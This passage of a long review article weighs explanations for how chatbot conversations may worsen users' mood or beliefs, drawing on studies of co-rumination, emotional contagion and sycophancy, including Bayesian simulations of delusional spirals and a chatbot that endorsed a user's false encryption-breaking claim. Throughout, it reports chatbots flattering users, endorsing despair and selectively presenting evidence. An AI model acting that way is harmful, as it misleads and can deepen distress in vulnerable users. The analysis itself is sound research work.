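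Some of the effect may come from using models on both sides of the conversation, as in Dohnány and colleagues' simulation. Six professionals and three graduate students reviewed a sample of first sessions and rated the patients' realism 3.77 out of 5 on average. Some recognised a hopeless back-and-forth in which the therapist should have changed direction. But one reviewer described a "metaphor argument" in which two AIs had got stuck, and considered the dialogue less realistic because of it.

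Steenstra and colleagues reply that the patient's realism is secondary, because a chatbot that goes along with a simulated patient's despair could do the same with a person. That is a fair argument about the chatbot's behavior, but it doesn't show how often a person would get worse as a result, and the simulated patients' decline made these transcripts look so alarming. The booklet's total of 489 adverse outcomes was by far the highest, which also suggests that, within this simulation, talking to any of the ordinary chatbots was better overall than reading alone.

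### Comfort without agreement

Much of what Steenstra and colleagues call co-rumination is agreement with the patient's bleak view of themselves, but a reply can be warm without agreeing. *What Users Cannot See* (Chi, Ganesan and colleagues, 2026) separates warmth from agreement by scoring replies for soothing, reframing and endorsing. Soothing means comforting the user, acknowledging their feelings and affirming their worth. Reframing means offering another interpretation, explaining a common psychological pattern or questioning where the user puts the blame. Endorsing means agreeing with the user's interpretation of events, including their moral judgement of the people involved. The paper also counts replies that heighten emotion as endorsing, although these were less common.

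Suppose a user writes that a friend cancelled dinner because she doesn't care. A reply can soothe by recognising that this hurts, reframe by suggesting that the friend may be overwhelmed, or endorse by stating as fact that she doesn't care. It can also do several of these at once. Across nearly 9,000 replies, the amount of soothing was almost unrelated to the amount of endorsing (a correlation of 0.04), so a reader can tell little from a kind tone about how far the chatbot has taken the user's side.

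Chi and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 about 3,000 Reddit posts, half of them venting and half asking for advice. The model answered each post with no persona, as a close friend and as a licensed therapist. Two judge models from other companies scored the replies. Both personas soothed more than the default, by 0.35 standard deviations for the friend and 0.48 for the therapist. Compared with the default, the friend endorsed more (by 0.21) and reframed slightly less (by 0.08), while the therapist endorsed less (by 0.10) and reframed more (by 0.22). Venting posts drew more endorsement than requests for advice, by 0.31 standard deviations.

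Chi and colleagues showed some of the replies to 94 American adults, with about three people rating each one. By majority vote, these lay raters caught only 60% of the endorsement that two clinically trained annotators had both identified, compared with 86% of the soothing and 67% of the reframing. They also found the friend and the therapist about equally helpful. If users miss endorsement as often, their approval will do little to discourage it when a developer trains a model on their ratings.

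The 60% figure is imprecise because it is based on 18 of 30 instances, and the gap between endorsing and reframing is small. The trained annotators also often disagreed about endorsement. Their agreement score was 0.40, compared with 0.80 for soothing, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Still, both annotators had agreed on all 30 instances, so the cases the lay raters missed were not all doubtful ones.

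Chi and colleagues scored only the model's first reply to each post and didn't measure how anyone felt afterwards. Co-rumination needs repetition, which a single reply can't show. The study found that endorsement, one ingredient of co-rumination, is present from the first reply and varies with the role the chatbot plays. It leaves open whether endorsement grows over a conversation, as it would in a spiral, and whether it makes people feel worse. Endorsement is also sometimes right, because the user really has been treated badly.

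### How a chatbot differs from a friend

A chatbot has no troubles of its own to disclose, so one of the nine areas in Rose's questionnaire, the respondent encouraging the friend to talk about problems, doesn't apply unless the chatbot is playing a character with troubles. The other eight can occur. But one-sided talk may be a weaker form of co-rumination. Malamut and Andrews found that pupils reported more co-rumination with classmates who also named them as someone to discuss problems with (3.61 on a scale of 1 to 5) than with classmates who didn't (3.09).

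The chatbot's lack of troubles also changes how a feedback loop could work. In the pairs that Schwartz-Mette and Rose studied, the listening friend became distressed too, and a distressed friend can bring new worries to the next conversation. A chatbot can affect the user only through its text. That may be enough if the mood contagion view is right that gloomy text can lower a reader's mood. But a friend can also help by reassuring the user from experience that other people go through the same thing, which a chatbot can't do.

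A chatbot also doesn't tire, whereas friends need to sleep, and most eventually lose patience or change the subject. In *Emotional Support with Conversational AI* (2026), users describe a chatbot as a place to vent when nobody else is available, for instance at 2 am. That could help someone who would otherwise lie awake alone. But the user has to be the one who stops, and rumination makes stopping difficult. There is a further risk if the chatbot replaces several friends, since the Finnish pupils with more confidants had slightly fewer symptoms.

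The most hopeful difference is that a developer can tell a chatbot to reframe. In the study by Chi and colleagues, one sentence asking the model to act as a therapist shifted its first replies in the right direction. But detailed therapy instructions did not protect ChatGPT's simulated patients, who had 12 breakdowns with the instructions and 7 without. Gemini's patients had only 2 with the same instructions, so the effect seems to depend heavily on the model.

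The style of therapy may also matter, because motivational interviewing relies on reflecting the patient's own words back to them, which could keep a hopeless exchange going. One of the reviewers in the study by Steenstra and colleagues saw "a lot of reflecting when there could have been some redirecting". The sessions in that study also ran to as many as 48 replies, long enough for a patient to weaken the effect of an instruction that works well in the first reply. Neither study tested length on its own, so its effect remains a guess.

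### Why it can feel like support

Shared delusion explains how a person might adopt a belief, but co-rumination better explains why someone would keep returning to a conversation that makes them feel worse. Among friends, co-rumination brings closeness as well as distress. The closeness is immediate and easy to notice, while the distress may build up slowly, and the person already has a problem to blame for it.

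One simulated patient's recorded reasoning included an unusually plain statement of this idea: "This feels validating, but confirms my hopelessness." A language model wrote that line, so it illustrates the idea but isn't evidence of what people feel. However, a clinician who looked at the results recognised the pattern from human therapy. Character.AI's simulated patients rated it highly but had many bad outcomes, and the clinician recalled that their own clients early in their career had liked them but done poorly.

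Comfort also plays a part in Dohnány and colleagues' account of shared delusion, where it mainly makes a false belief seem credible. In co-rumination, comfort can keep the conversation going even when every belief in it is true. This makes the co-rumination view harder to test with short studies. *Human-AI Interactions and the Psychological Triad* (2025) describes an experiment in which venting to a chatbot reduced young adults' negative feelings, at least when they were fairly worked up. That is evidence against the idea that venting to a chatbot is harmful in general. But co-rumination would also predict relief straight after a conversation, so only measurements over weeks could separate helpful venting from harmful venting.

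Co-rumination is a poor fit for Allan Brooks's case, since his conversations contained little distress to dwell on until the talk of surveillance began. It better fits a user who talks every night about a breakup or a hostile workplace. The remedy also differs. For shared delusion, it is to separate the pair. For co-rumination, van der Mey-Baijens and colleagues (2025) recommend that adolescents keep seeking support from friends and learn to reinterpret and solve problems together. A chatbot could similarly stay in the conversation and try to change its direction.

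## The view that it is mood contagion

In mood contagion, a person's mood can shift towards that of whoever they are dealing with. Unlike co-rumination, this can happen whatever the subject of conversation. If chatbot replies have this effect, gloomy ones could lower a user's mood and excited ones could raise it, even when the chatbot shares none of the user's beliefs.

### Catching a feeling without a face

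The psychologists Elaine Hatfield, John Cacioppo and Richard Rapson set out the standard theory of mood contagion in the early 1990s. It has three steps. People automatically copy the facial expressions, voice, posture and movements of the person in front of them. Feedback from their own bodies then leads them to feel the matching emotion, as when someone who has started to smile or slump begins to feel happy or sad. The two people's emotions then converge. The second step is weakly supported, since research on facial feedback has found only a small effect of expressions on feelings.

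Someone reading a chatbot's text has no face or voice to copy. They may pick up its wording, but typing a gloomy word doesn't change their posture. Any convergence in mood would have to happen another way, most likely through social appraisal. Horesh, Hasson-Ohayon and Harwood-Gross (2021), in *The Contagion of Psychopathology across Different Psychiatric Disorders*, explain that people look to others' reactions to work out how they feel themselves, and that fear and anxiety can spread this way. A chatbot can supply such a reaction in writing, for instance by treating a missed lunch as alarming. But this is more conscious than mimicry and closer to persuasion. Words may also spread emotion less effectively than a face or voice does. In an experiment described by the Association for Psychological Science, listeners caught the emotion a speaker displayed, not the one he said he felt.

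### Do friends pass on depression?

A 1999 meta-analysis of studies on depressive contagion, by the psychologists Thomas Joiner and Jennifer Katz, supported the idea that depression can spread between people. According to Horesh and colleagues, it included many laboratory experiments on low mood. In some, people met a depressed person, and in others they only listened to a tape recording of one. The recordings are relevant to chatbots because listeners could not see the depressed person's face, though they could still hear the voice. Laboratory experiments like these can show that a short encounter lowers someone's mood, but not that it causes lasting depression.

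Studies of everyday life cover longer periods but are harder to interpret. Horesh and colleagues cite one, with more than 12,000 people, in which a person was 93% more likely to be depressed if someone directly connected to them was. The figure was 43% at two steps' distance and 37% at three. Contagion could produce this pattern, but *Spreading of components of mood in adolescent social networks* names two other processes that could also produce it. People may become friends because they are already alike, and friends may share circumstances that affect them all, such as a bad school or a local factory closure.

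Universities that assign roommates at random remove the first problem. Haeffel and Hames (2014), in *Cognitive Vulnerability to Depression Can Be Contagious*, followed 103 such pairs through their first six months at an American university. A roommate's depressive symptoms at the start did not predict the other's later symptoms. A roommate's tendency to brood did predict more brooding in the other after three and six months, perhaps through co-rumination, and it also predicted more depressive symptoms. So the students seemed to catch a way of dwelling on bad moods rather than the moods themselves. Haeffel and Hames criticise earlier research on contagion for letting people choose their own company. That criticism applies less to laboratory experiments, where the researcher decides who meets whom.

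Another study of roommates who had not known each other before, *Understanding the role of depressive symptoms in academic outcomes*, did find that their depressive symptoms became linked, but only in closer pairs. However, it compared symptoms measured at the same time, so a shared misfortune could explain some of the link. Reviews of research on adolescents point to a modest effect at most. *Best friends' and adolescents' depressive symptoms in early adolescence* (Yang, Tian and Zhang, 2026) cites one review that found peers have a small influence on depressive symptoms, and another in which only four of seven studies found peers growing more alike.

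*Detecting Emotional Contagion in Massive Social Networks* (Coviello, Sohn and colleagues, 2014) used rain to separate contagion from the effects of shared circumstances. Rain changes the emotional content of people's Facebook posts, and the study found that it also changed the posts of their friends in cities where it was dry. For each person the rain affected directly, it altered the emotional expression of one or two others. Friends in different cities don't share the weather, and rain doesn't depend on who befriends whom, so the study is good evidence that written emotional expression spreads, although what people write is only a rough guide to how they feel.

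### The Facebook experiment

The best-known test of contagion through text is Kramer, Guillory and Hancock's *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* (2014). For a week in January 2012, the researchers altered the news feeds of 689,003 Facebook users. They hid some posts containing positive words from one group and some posts containing negative words from another. Each such post had a 10% to 90% chance of being hidden, depending on the user. Control groups had a comparable number of posts hidden at random. Software then counted the emotional words in the users' own posts.

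When users saw fewer positive posts, the share of positive words in their own posts fell by 0.1 percentage points, or one word in a thousand, and the share of negative words rose by 0.04 points. When they saw fewer negative posts, negative words fell by 0.07 points and positive words rose by 0.06. The largest of these effects had a Cohen's d of 0.02, so the group averages differed by 2% of a standard deviation. If you picked one user at random from each group, the two would differ in the expected direction about 50.6% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

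Kramer and colleagues argue that such small effects still matter because the change to the feed was slight, many other things influence mood, and on a network of Facebook's size even a small effect would amount to hundreds of thousands of emotional expressions a day. This is a reasonable argument about public health, but it does little to explain a spiral, in which one person changes a great deal. The result also doesn't set an upper limit on a chatbot's effect, because the hidden posts were not addressed to the user, whereas a chatbot responds to what the user has just written.

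They also concluded that text alone can carry emotion. They thought users were doing more than mimicking what they read, because hiding positive posts made them write more negative words as well as fewer positive ones. Panger, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, points out that hiding positive posts also raises the proportion of negative ones. About 46.8% of posts contained positive words and 22.4% contained negative ones. If no post contained both, hiding half of the positive posts would raise the negative share of the feed from 22.4% to about 29%. Users might then simply have copied the words they saw more often.

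Critics also doubted that word counts measure mood. The psychologist John Grohol, quoted in Smithsonian Magazine, objected that the method suits books and long articles but fails on short posts, where it misses sarcasm and emojis. *Emotional States vs. Emotional Words in Social Media* (2015) compared word counts with a separate measure of emotion for 515 Facebook and 448 Twitter users and found correlations of only 0.1 to 0.2. With such a weak measure, the experiment could have understated a real effect on feelings or detected only a change in vocabulary. The researchers didn't ask users how they felt, so the results can't show which happened. They also didn't get users' specific consent, and the journal's editor, Verma, later wrote in *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction* that Facebook's practices may not have fully respected the principles of informed consent.

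### Tone in conversations with chatbots

In *Increasing happiness through conversations with artificial intelligence* (Heffner, Qin and colleagues, 2025), 334 Americans each had three conversations of about five minutes with GPT-4 on assigned topics, such as gratitude, regret or a time they felt depressed. Another 193 people wrote short journal entries on the same topics. Everyone rated their happiness from 0 to 100 after each conversation or entry. People who chatted reported being happier than those who journaled on nine of the twelve topics, and the gap was widest for the most negative topics.

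Other copies of GPT-4 scored the tone of the conversations from 0 (very negative) to 10 (very positive). Users with a more positive tone tended to get more positive replies, and the chatbot was more positive than the user in 90% of cases. Heffner and colleagues' regression line predicts replies averaging about 5 for a user whose tone averaged 2, and about 8.6 for a user who averaged 8. The user's tone and the chatbot's each predicted the user's happiness afterwards, even with the other held constant.

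Within conversations, users and the chatbot appeared to influence each other equally. Each side's tone predicted the tone of the other's next message with a coefficient of 0.35. Each side's own previous tone was a weaker predictor of its next message (0.21 for users and 0.18 for the chatbot). In the toy equations, these figures give a multiplier of about 0.55, so a shift in tone would shrink by nearly half with each exchange. This suggests that shifts in tone fade rather than spiral. The calculation is rough, because errors in scoring tone can make influence look weaker than it is, and an average over hundreds of ordinary people could hide a few for whom the shifts grow. The conversations were also short, averaging fewer than four exchanges.

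The result also does not prove that users caught the chatbot's mood. Heffner and colleagues did not randomise its tone, and people may simply enjoy getting an attentive reply. Their own explanation relies more on expectations, because people were happier when their later messages turned out more positive than their first. Randomised trials of longer use could test whether any lift in mood lasts.

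Companion chatbots, designed to act as friends or partners, are a harder case. In *Illusions of Intimacy*, Chu, Gerard and colleagues (2025) extracted more than 30,000 conversations from screenshots that users had posted on Reddit, and scored each turn for eight emotions. They then compared how the user's and the chatbot's scores changed over the conversation, allowing for one to lag behind the other. The scores matched more closely in real pairs than in pairs assembled at random. This shows the chatbot wasn't giving stock replies, but some of the match may come from the subject, because two parties discussing a funeral will both use sad words.

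The matching was strongest for joy, with a coefficient of 0.33, against 0.17 for sadness and 0.11 for anger. Overall, the chatbots expressed more joy and optimism than users and less anger and disgust, though slightly more sadness. For seven of the eight emotions, the user was usually the first to express it strongly, so this is mostly evidence that chatbots follow users. Chu and colleagues warn that the screenshots were short, with a median of five turns, and that people tend to share the most sensational ones. They also could not measure how any user felt.

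### A cheerful partner can help or harm

If tone spreads, a chatbot that is always somewhat more cheerful than its user should lift a low mood. Heffner and colleagues found that users' tone rose during conversations on negative topics. In those conversations, the chatbot's messages accounted for most of the explained variation in what users wrote next. Steenstra and colleagues found the opposite in simulated therapy, where a Character.AI "Psychologist" adopted the patient's despair. The effect probably depends largely on whether a chatbot keeps its own tone or takes on the user's.

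Research on people is divided about whether one person's good mood can improve another's. Joiner told the Association for Psychological Science that a partner's good mood seldom lifts a depressed person's mood. But Science News Explores' *Friends' good moods can be contagious* reports a study in which teenagers with at least five friends who weren't depressed were half as likely to become depressed over the next 6 to 12 months as those with none. Teenagers with many healthy friends may also have other advantages that explain the difference. *Perceiving Positive Facial Expression Can Relieve Depressive Moods* (Yamashita and Yamamoto, 2021) found in an experiment with 49 people that pictures of happy faces slightly improved mood, even in those with mild depressive symptoms. This may not apply to a chatbot without an avatar, because it has no face to show.

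The same cheerfulness could be dangerous for someone who is becoming manic. A friend might respond to a string of grand plans with concern, whereas a chatbot that matches joy more closely than other emotions would add its own enthusiasm. Heffner and colleagues saw no sign of this effect. On positive topics, users' tone fell slightly while the chatbot's stayed level. But describing a perfect day for five minutes is very different from a manic episode, so the result is weak evidence about people who are becoming manic.

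### From mood to belief

Mood could affect belief through mood-congruent judgment, the tendency to judge things in line with how one feels. Low mood may bring sad memories to mind more easily, and people may also treat their mood as information about whatever they are judging. In an experiment published in 1983 by the psychologists Eric Johnson and Amos Tversky, people who had read a sad account of someone's death gave higher estimates of how often people die from various causes. This gives the contagion view some support, because a short text changed both mood and judgment.

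A similar process could start a spiral. A user whose mood has dropped might be quicker to believe that colleagues left them out of lunch on purpose, and might then write more suspiciously. The chatbot's reply matches that tone, and the user's mood drops further. In an elated user, the same process could make a weak idea look brilliant.

But the estimates in Johnson and Tversky's experiment rose about as much for causes of death that had nothing to do with the story. Mood seems to tilt judgment in general rather than supply a particular belief. Elation might help explain why Allan Brooks overrated his theory, but it can't explain why he believed the theory had broken 1024-bit encryption, a claim he got from ChatGPT's text. Similarly, brooding spread between Haeffel and Hames's roommates, but a tendency to draw negative conclusions about an event's causes and consequences, or about one's own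 worth, did not spread reliably. Haeffel and Hames suspect that habits of thought change more easily than the content of thought.

The results of Chi and colleagues also suggest that a reply's tone may not match its content, so a chatbot can endorse a delusion calmly or reject it cheerfully. A developer who monitored only tone would probably have seen nothing wrong in the first days of Brooks's conversations, when he and ChatGPT both sounded excited about the mathematics.

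## The view that even a rational user can be misled

On a fourth view, even a healthy, careful person who reasons correctly from what they read can become sure of something false if they are wrong about how the chatbot chooses its replies. In the other three models, shared delusion, co-rumination and mood contagion, the user has some weakness, such as an illness, a habit of dwelling on problems or a changeable mood.

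### Five agreeing replies

In an invented example, a user gives their own theory a 10% chance of being right, which is odds of 1 to 9. They describe it to a chatbot, which agrees. The user assumes that a knowledgeable source is twice as likely to agree with a correct theory as with a wrong one, so they double the odds. This follows Bayes' rule, the standard way to revise a probability, which multiplies the odds by how many times more likely the evidence is if the idea is true than if it is false. After five agreeing replies, the odds are 32 to 9, and the user is 78% confident.

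If the chatbot would have agreed whether or not the theory was true, its agreement is no evidence, and the probability that the theory is correct is still 10%. Most chatbots fall in between. Suppose one agrees automatically half the time and otherwise gives an honest opinion, agreeing with two-thirds of correct theories and one-third of wrong ones. Each agreement then favours the theory by only 5 to 4, and five agreements raise its probability to 25%. A disagreement still counts in full, 2 to 1 against the theory, because this chatbot disagrees only when it is giving an honest opinion.

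### A simulated conversation

Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, simulated conversations of this kind. The simulated user starts out believing there is a 50% chance that vaccines are safe. In the simulation, they are safe.

In each round, the user voices an opinion, chosen at random in proportion to her confidence, so if she is 70% confident in one side, she voices it 70% of the time. The bot then privately looks at two pieces of evidence, each with a 60% chance of pointing to the truth. It reports one piece to the user, who updates her belief by Bayes' rule.

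An impartial reply reports one of the two pieces at random. A sycophantic reply gives whichever report, possibly made up, would most raise the user's confidence in the opinion she has just voiced. The sycophancy rate is the probability that a given reply is sycophantic. The bot's replies don't favor any particular opinion, and they support the truth just as readily if that is what she voices.

Chandra and colleagues call a spiral catastrophic if the user reaches 99% confidence in the falsehood within 100 rounds. With these numbers, that takes 12 more reports for the false side than for the true one. They ran 10,000 conversations at each sycophancy rate. "Naive" users, who assumed the bot was impartial, almost never spiralled when it was. They spiralled significantly more often when one reply in ten was sycophantic, and half of them did when every reply was. Konigsberg (2026), in *The Sycophancy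 Externality*, reran the model with 50 rounds and found a spiral rate of 44.5% when four replies in five were sycophantic.

Chandra and colleagues also simulated a bot that made up reports at random, regardless of the user's opinion, to separate the effect of sycophancy from that of invention. This bot caused some spirals too, but fewer than the sycophantic bot at every rate above zero. Random errors don't depend on what the user has just written, so they are less likely to keep pushing the user in one direction.

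### Misleading with true facts

A bot that may report only true evidence can still choose which of two pieces to report. If the user voices the false view, an impartial bot reports evidence for it 40% of the time. A sycophantic bot does so whenever at least one piece supports that view, which is 64% of the time. The naive user assumes each report was picked at random, so she doesn't allow for the piece she never saw.

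Limiting the bot to true statements helps. If a user is already convinced of the falsehood and voices it every round, most reports from a bot that can invent evidence will support her once its sycophancy rate passes about 17%. For a bot limited to true statements, the threshold is about 42%. Below these thresholds, her conviction tends to weaken, although a chance run of misleading evidence can still make an undecided user 99% confident in the falsehood. In the simulations, truthful bots caused fewer spirals among naive users than bots that could invent evidence, but still significantly more than an impartial bot, even at a sycophancy rate of 10%.

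### Users who know about sycophancy

Chandra and colleagues then simulated an "informed" user, who knows how the bot chooses its sycophantic replies but not how often it gives them. During the conversation, she estimates the sycophancy rate and the safety of vaccines together. This works well on average. With a very sycophantic bot, she learns to discount the replies, and her confidence that vaccines are safe stays close to 50%.

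A user who knows that a chatbot may be sycophantic is not fully protected, because the bot may agree with her either because she is right or because it is sycophantic. A bot that always agrees is easy to recognise, but one that is sycophantic in three replies out of ten disagrees often enough to look honest. At sycophancy rates from 10% to 50%, informed users therefore spiralled significantly more often than they did with an impartial bot, but they spiralled less often as the rate rose above 50%. Bots that selected true facts misled informed users more than bots that made facts up, probably because their sycophancy was harder to detect.

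The remaining risk is small, however. The rates for informed users fit on a chart that ends at 1.5%, as the trade publication PPC Land points out, while the chart for naive users runs to 60%. In Konigsberg's shorter conversations, fewer than 0.2% of informed users spiralled. Low rates are to be expected from probability theory, because someone who starts out 50% sure of a claim and correctly understands how evidence reaches her can become 99% sure of a falsehood at most about one time in 99, averaged over the sycophancy rates she considers possible.

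The naive user is an "ideal Bayesian", as the title puts it, only in her arithmetic. She is wrong about her source, and that mistake causes most of the spirals. Chandra and colleagues reply that even a slight increase in risk matters for a product with a billion users, but as with the Facebook experiment, an effect this small is unlikely to explain any particular spiral.

Each simulated user may resemble some real people. *Mislearning from Censored Data* (2018) cites an experiment by the economist Enke in which people saw evidence that had already been selected. Most either ignored the selection completely or corrected for it fully.

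### A number game

Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, prove a related result about a chatbot that produces examples as if the user's hypothesis were true. Each user sees examples that fit their own hypothesis and grows surer of it without getting any closer to the truth. On average, the share of users who favour the right hypothesis stays the same. If 30% favoured it before, about 30% will favour it afterwards, since each hypothesis gains support only in proportion to how many people already held it.

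They tested this on 557 people with a version of a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason introduced in 1960. Participants saw the numbers 2-4-6 and had to work out the rule behind them, which was that all three numbers were even. In each of three rounds, participants told a chatbot their guess, rated their confidence from 0 to 100 and received another sequence. For someone who guessed "increases by 2", a confirming chatbot might offer 8-10-12 and a disconfirming one 2-8-14. A third chatbot gave random even numbers, and a fourth, GPT-5.1, had no instructions about which sequences to choose.

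| Chatbot | Found the rule | Change in confidence |
|---|---:|---:|
| Random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| Disconfirming | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| Confirming | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| GPT-5.1, no special instructions | 5.9% | +5.4 |

The ordinary chatbot had much the same effect as one told to confirm every guess. The confirming chatbot's sequences all obeyed the true rule, so the result is also evidence that true examples can mislead real people. In a fifth group, whose chatbot was told to make people feel intelligent and correct, 11.8% found the rule, so praise does not seem to have been the main problem.

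The difference in discovery between the confirming and disconfirming chatbots was not statistically significant. In the random group, 16.1% of participants gave no final confidence rating, compared with 1.8% in the confirming group, which may have distorted the averages. Most importantly, the typical session lasted about five minutes, and a 5-point rise in confidence about a number puzzle is far from a delusion. Other experiments, on attitude extremity and overconfidence, have used topics that people care about more.

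### What the models leave out

In both models, the user has a fixed set of hypotheses, and Chandra and colleagues allow only two. A model in which the bot can only support or oppose existing ideas can't produce the kind of escalation seen in Allan Brooks's case, where ChatGPT itself introduced the idea that his theory had broken encryption.

The result also depends on how strongly the user believes the idea at the start. Few people begin by thinking there is a 50% chance that they have overturned mathematics. If Chandra's user began at 10%, she would voice the false idea in only one round out of ten, and a sycophantic bot would mostly support the sensible view. Real users probably bring up an exciting idea much more often than their confidence in it would suggest, as the user in the opening example did, and that would tilt the replies towards the idea.

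Brooks's chats also differ from the model in how ChatGPT responded to his doubts. A bot that simply backed his latest opinion would have agreed with them, but ChatGPT reassured him. It may have been responding to what he seemed to hope for, or to the weeks of enthusiasm already in its context. Either way, it acted more like an advocate for the theory than the simulated bot does.

The simulated user also has no other source of information. If she is 99% confident and hears one honest objection, as strong as a single report from the bot, her confidence drops only to 98.5%. Outside evidence can be much stronger than that, as Gemini's verdict was for Brooks. Konigsberg adds a second person, but only to see what the user passes on, so the simulation doesn't show whether a friend could change her mind.

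Konigsberg found that, at a sycophancy rate of 80%, talking to an informed user left the second person 9.4 points less confident of the truth than if the bot had been impartial. For a naive user, the figure was 9.8 points. Konigsberg concludes that informed users quietly spread the chatbot's bias. But an informed user who rightly stays near 50% has no information to pass on, whereas the same user would have learned the truth from an impartial bot. Much of the 9.4-point gap may therefore reflect information the second person never received rather than bias the user passed on.

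These users also don't check what they read. *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification* (Cheng and Reshidi, 2026) models users who do check, and a company that wants its product to look as reliable as advertised. If users check surprising answers sufficiently more often than expected ones, the company's best policy includes some sycophancy, presumably because users then miss errors that match what they already believe. The usual explanation for sycophancy is training on users' approval, but here the company has a motive for it even when agreement itself earns no reward. If users check at the same rate however surprising an answer is, the company's best policy is still not honest, and it exaggerates how far the truth is from what the user believes.

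Finally, the simulated users have no feelings. Chandra and colleagues acknowledge that their model doesn't cover excessive time with a chatbot or withdrawal from other people. Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti (2026), in *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap*, include both flattery and the echoing of beliefs in their equations. Emotional bonds may also matter, since *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) found that in every case it studied, a chatbot had claimed romantic or strong platonic affinity for the user.

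These omissions limit how far the theory applies, but they don't refute its main claim that a spiral can happen without illness or careless reasoning. That claim doesn't show that most people who spiral were reasoning well, and the same selection of evidence could also mislead an ill or lonely user.

### Warnings, accuracy and neutral questions

An experiment with 2,610 people casts doubt on the view that the main problem is a false picture of the source, and that correcting this picture should therefore help a great deal. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. Participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that treated their behaviour as justified. Some saw a banner throughout the conversation warning that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong.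 They trusted the chatbot slightly less, but they were about as sure that they had been in the right, and no more willing to make amends.

Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that sycophancy may work partly by making people feel understood, an effect the warnings did not reduce. If so, the rational models leave out part of how sycophancy works. However, the warnings lowered trust by only 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations, and lowered people's sense of being right by 0.08 or 0.09, which was not statistically significant. These estimates are too close to establish firmly that warnings change trust more than they change influence.

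Warnings worked better in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026). Across two experiments with 3,208 people, a short notice that chatbots can have motives and present information selectively cut political persuasion by about half. The chatbot mostly argued against the participant's initial view, and people may find it easier to use a warning against arguments they already want to resist. The subjects of the two studies also differed, so the comparison doesn't show whether agreement makes a warning fail.

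Making chatbots more accurate should also help, but only partly. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) instructed GPT-4o to argue for conspiracy theories that participants were unsure about. Belief rose by 11.9 points out of 100 under the model's normal settings, and by 4.6 points when its instructions required accurate arguments. Part of this difference came from conversations in which the model didn't argue for the theory. In those where it did, the effect was still 64% of its normal size, even though only about 6% of the model's claims in the accurate condition were clearly false. Because the model was instructed to persuade participants rather than please them, the study is evidence about selective truth and only indirectly about sycophancy.

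Chandra and colleagues therefore recommend reducing sycophancy itself. Training a model to do this could also make it less able to accept valid corrections, because *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) found that deferring to a user's false claim and accepting a user's valid correction draw on partly overlapping components inside a model.

Users can also withhold the opinion that a sycophantic reply depends on. In Chandra's model, a bot without information about which side the user favours has no way to please her. *Ask Don't Tell*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, provides some evidence that this applies to real chatbots. It reports that the phrasing of a user's input affects how sycophantic the reply is. Brooks's neutral second question to Gemini fits that finding, though a chatbot with a memory feature may already have stored the opinion that the user leaves out.

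## The view that the user drives the delusion

In each explanation so far, the chatbot's replies help make the user worse. Sceptics think the illness usually comes first. In their view, a person who is becoming psychotic brings a delusion to the chatbot, much as earlier patients had delusions about the radio, and would have fallen ill without the chatbot.

John Torous, a Harvard psychiatrist who specialises in psychosis, expected to see a wave of patients with "AI psychosis". It never came, and he began to doubt the news reports, he recalls in Harvard's interview *What to make of ‘AI psychosis’?* (2026).

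### Two centuries of machines in delusions

People had delusions about machines long before machines could reply to them. Bokhari, Osman and colleagues (2026), in *Technology-Themed Persecutory and Related Presentations of Delusions in the Digital Age*, trace such delusions back to 1810, when John Haslam described a patient who believed that an "air loom" controlled him with magnetically charged gases. In 1919 the psychoanalyst Victor Tausk wrote about patients who blamed "influencing machines" for their thoughts and movements. In Slovenian psychiatric records from 1881 to 2000, delusions of influence and control became more common after radio and television arrived. At one American clinic between 2016 and 2024, 104 of 201 patients with delusions had at least one about technology, and the odds of having one rose by about 15% a year.

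Psychiatrists use the term pathoplasticity for the way culture shapes the content of a delusion while the underlying themes, such as being watched or controlled, stay much the same. Torous points out that nobody would reasonably conclude that television makes people psychotic. Some patients who had never used the internet had delusions about it, so a technology can apparently become part of a delusion just by being well known. The claim that a technology has made healthy people ill isn't new either. In 2011 Israeli psychiatrists described internet-related psychosis in three people with no psychiatric history.

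This history is weaker evidence than it looks, because the record studies counted the themes of delusions among people who were already patients. Such a count can't show whether the radio made anyone ill. Bokhari and colleagues also admit that the idea risks being circular, since any new technology that turns up in delusions seems to confirm it. A better test would be to predict which themes will appear and disappear.

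In *AI psychosis is not a new threat*, Carlbring and Andersson (2025) regard the chatbot cases as familiar illness in a modern form. But they think interactivity may change the risk, because a fluent reply can seem authoritative or personal. Torous agrees, because he can convince a patient that the television isn't talking to them, but a chatbot really is talking to them.

### Heavy use as a symptom

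The sceptics have a better argument, which is that becoming ill may lead people to use chatbots heavily. Early psychosis is confusing, and people in that state "are hungry for answers", the Vanderbilt researcher Julia Sheffield says in Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026). A chatbot offers answers at any hour. Someone who is becoming manic also sleeps less and has more hours to fill. A relative who noticed the heavy chatbot use first could mistake it for the cause of the illness.

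*Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a 19-year-old man who thought online media were sending him coded messages about a "mission". He avoided drinking water because he feared it would dissolve the messages. Doctors diagnosed a first episode of psychosis and prescribed an antipsychotic. Over the following weeks, he went from a few hours of gaming and social media to spending most evenings alone with an AI chatbot. Since this change came after his diagnosis, the chatbot is unlikely to have caused his illness, though it may have slowed his recovery.

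Some cases will also be coincidence. The University of Michigan's *AI and psychosis* cites data showing that 22% of Americans aged 18 to 21 use generative AI for mental health advice. Those are peak years for the onset of psychosis, so many people who would have become psychotic anyway will have confided in a chatbot shortly beforehand.

Sceptics can also argue that the chatbot's agreement matters less than it seems. A delusion by definition withstands contrary evidence, so if disagreement from the chatbot would have changed nothing, its agreement may not have changed much either.

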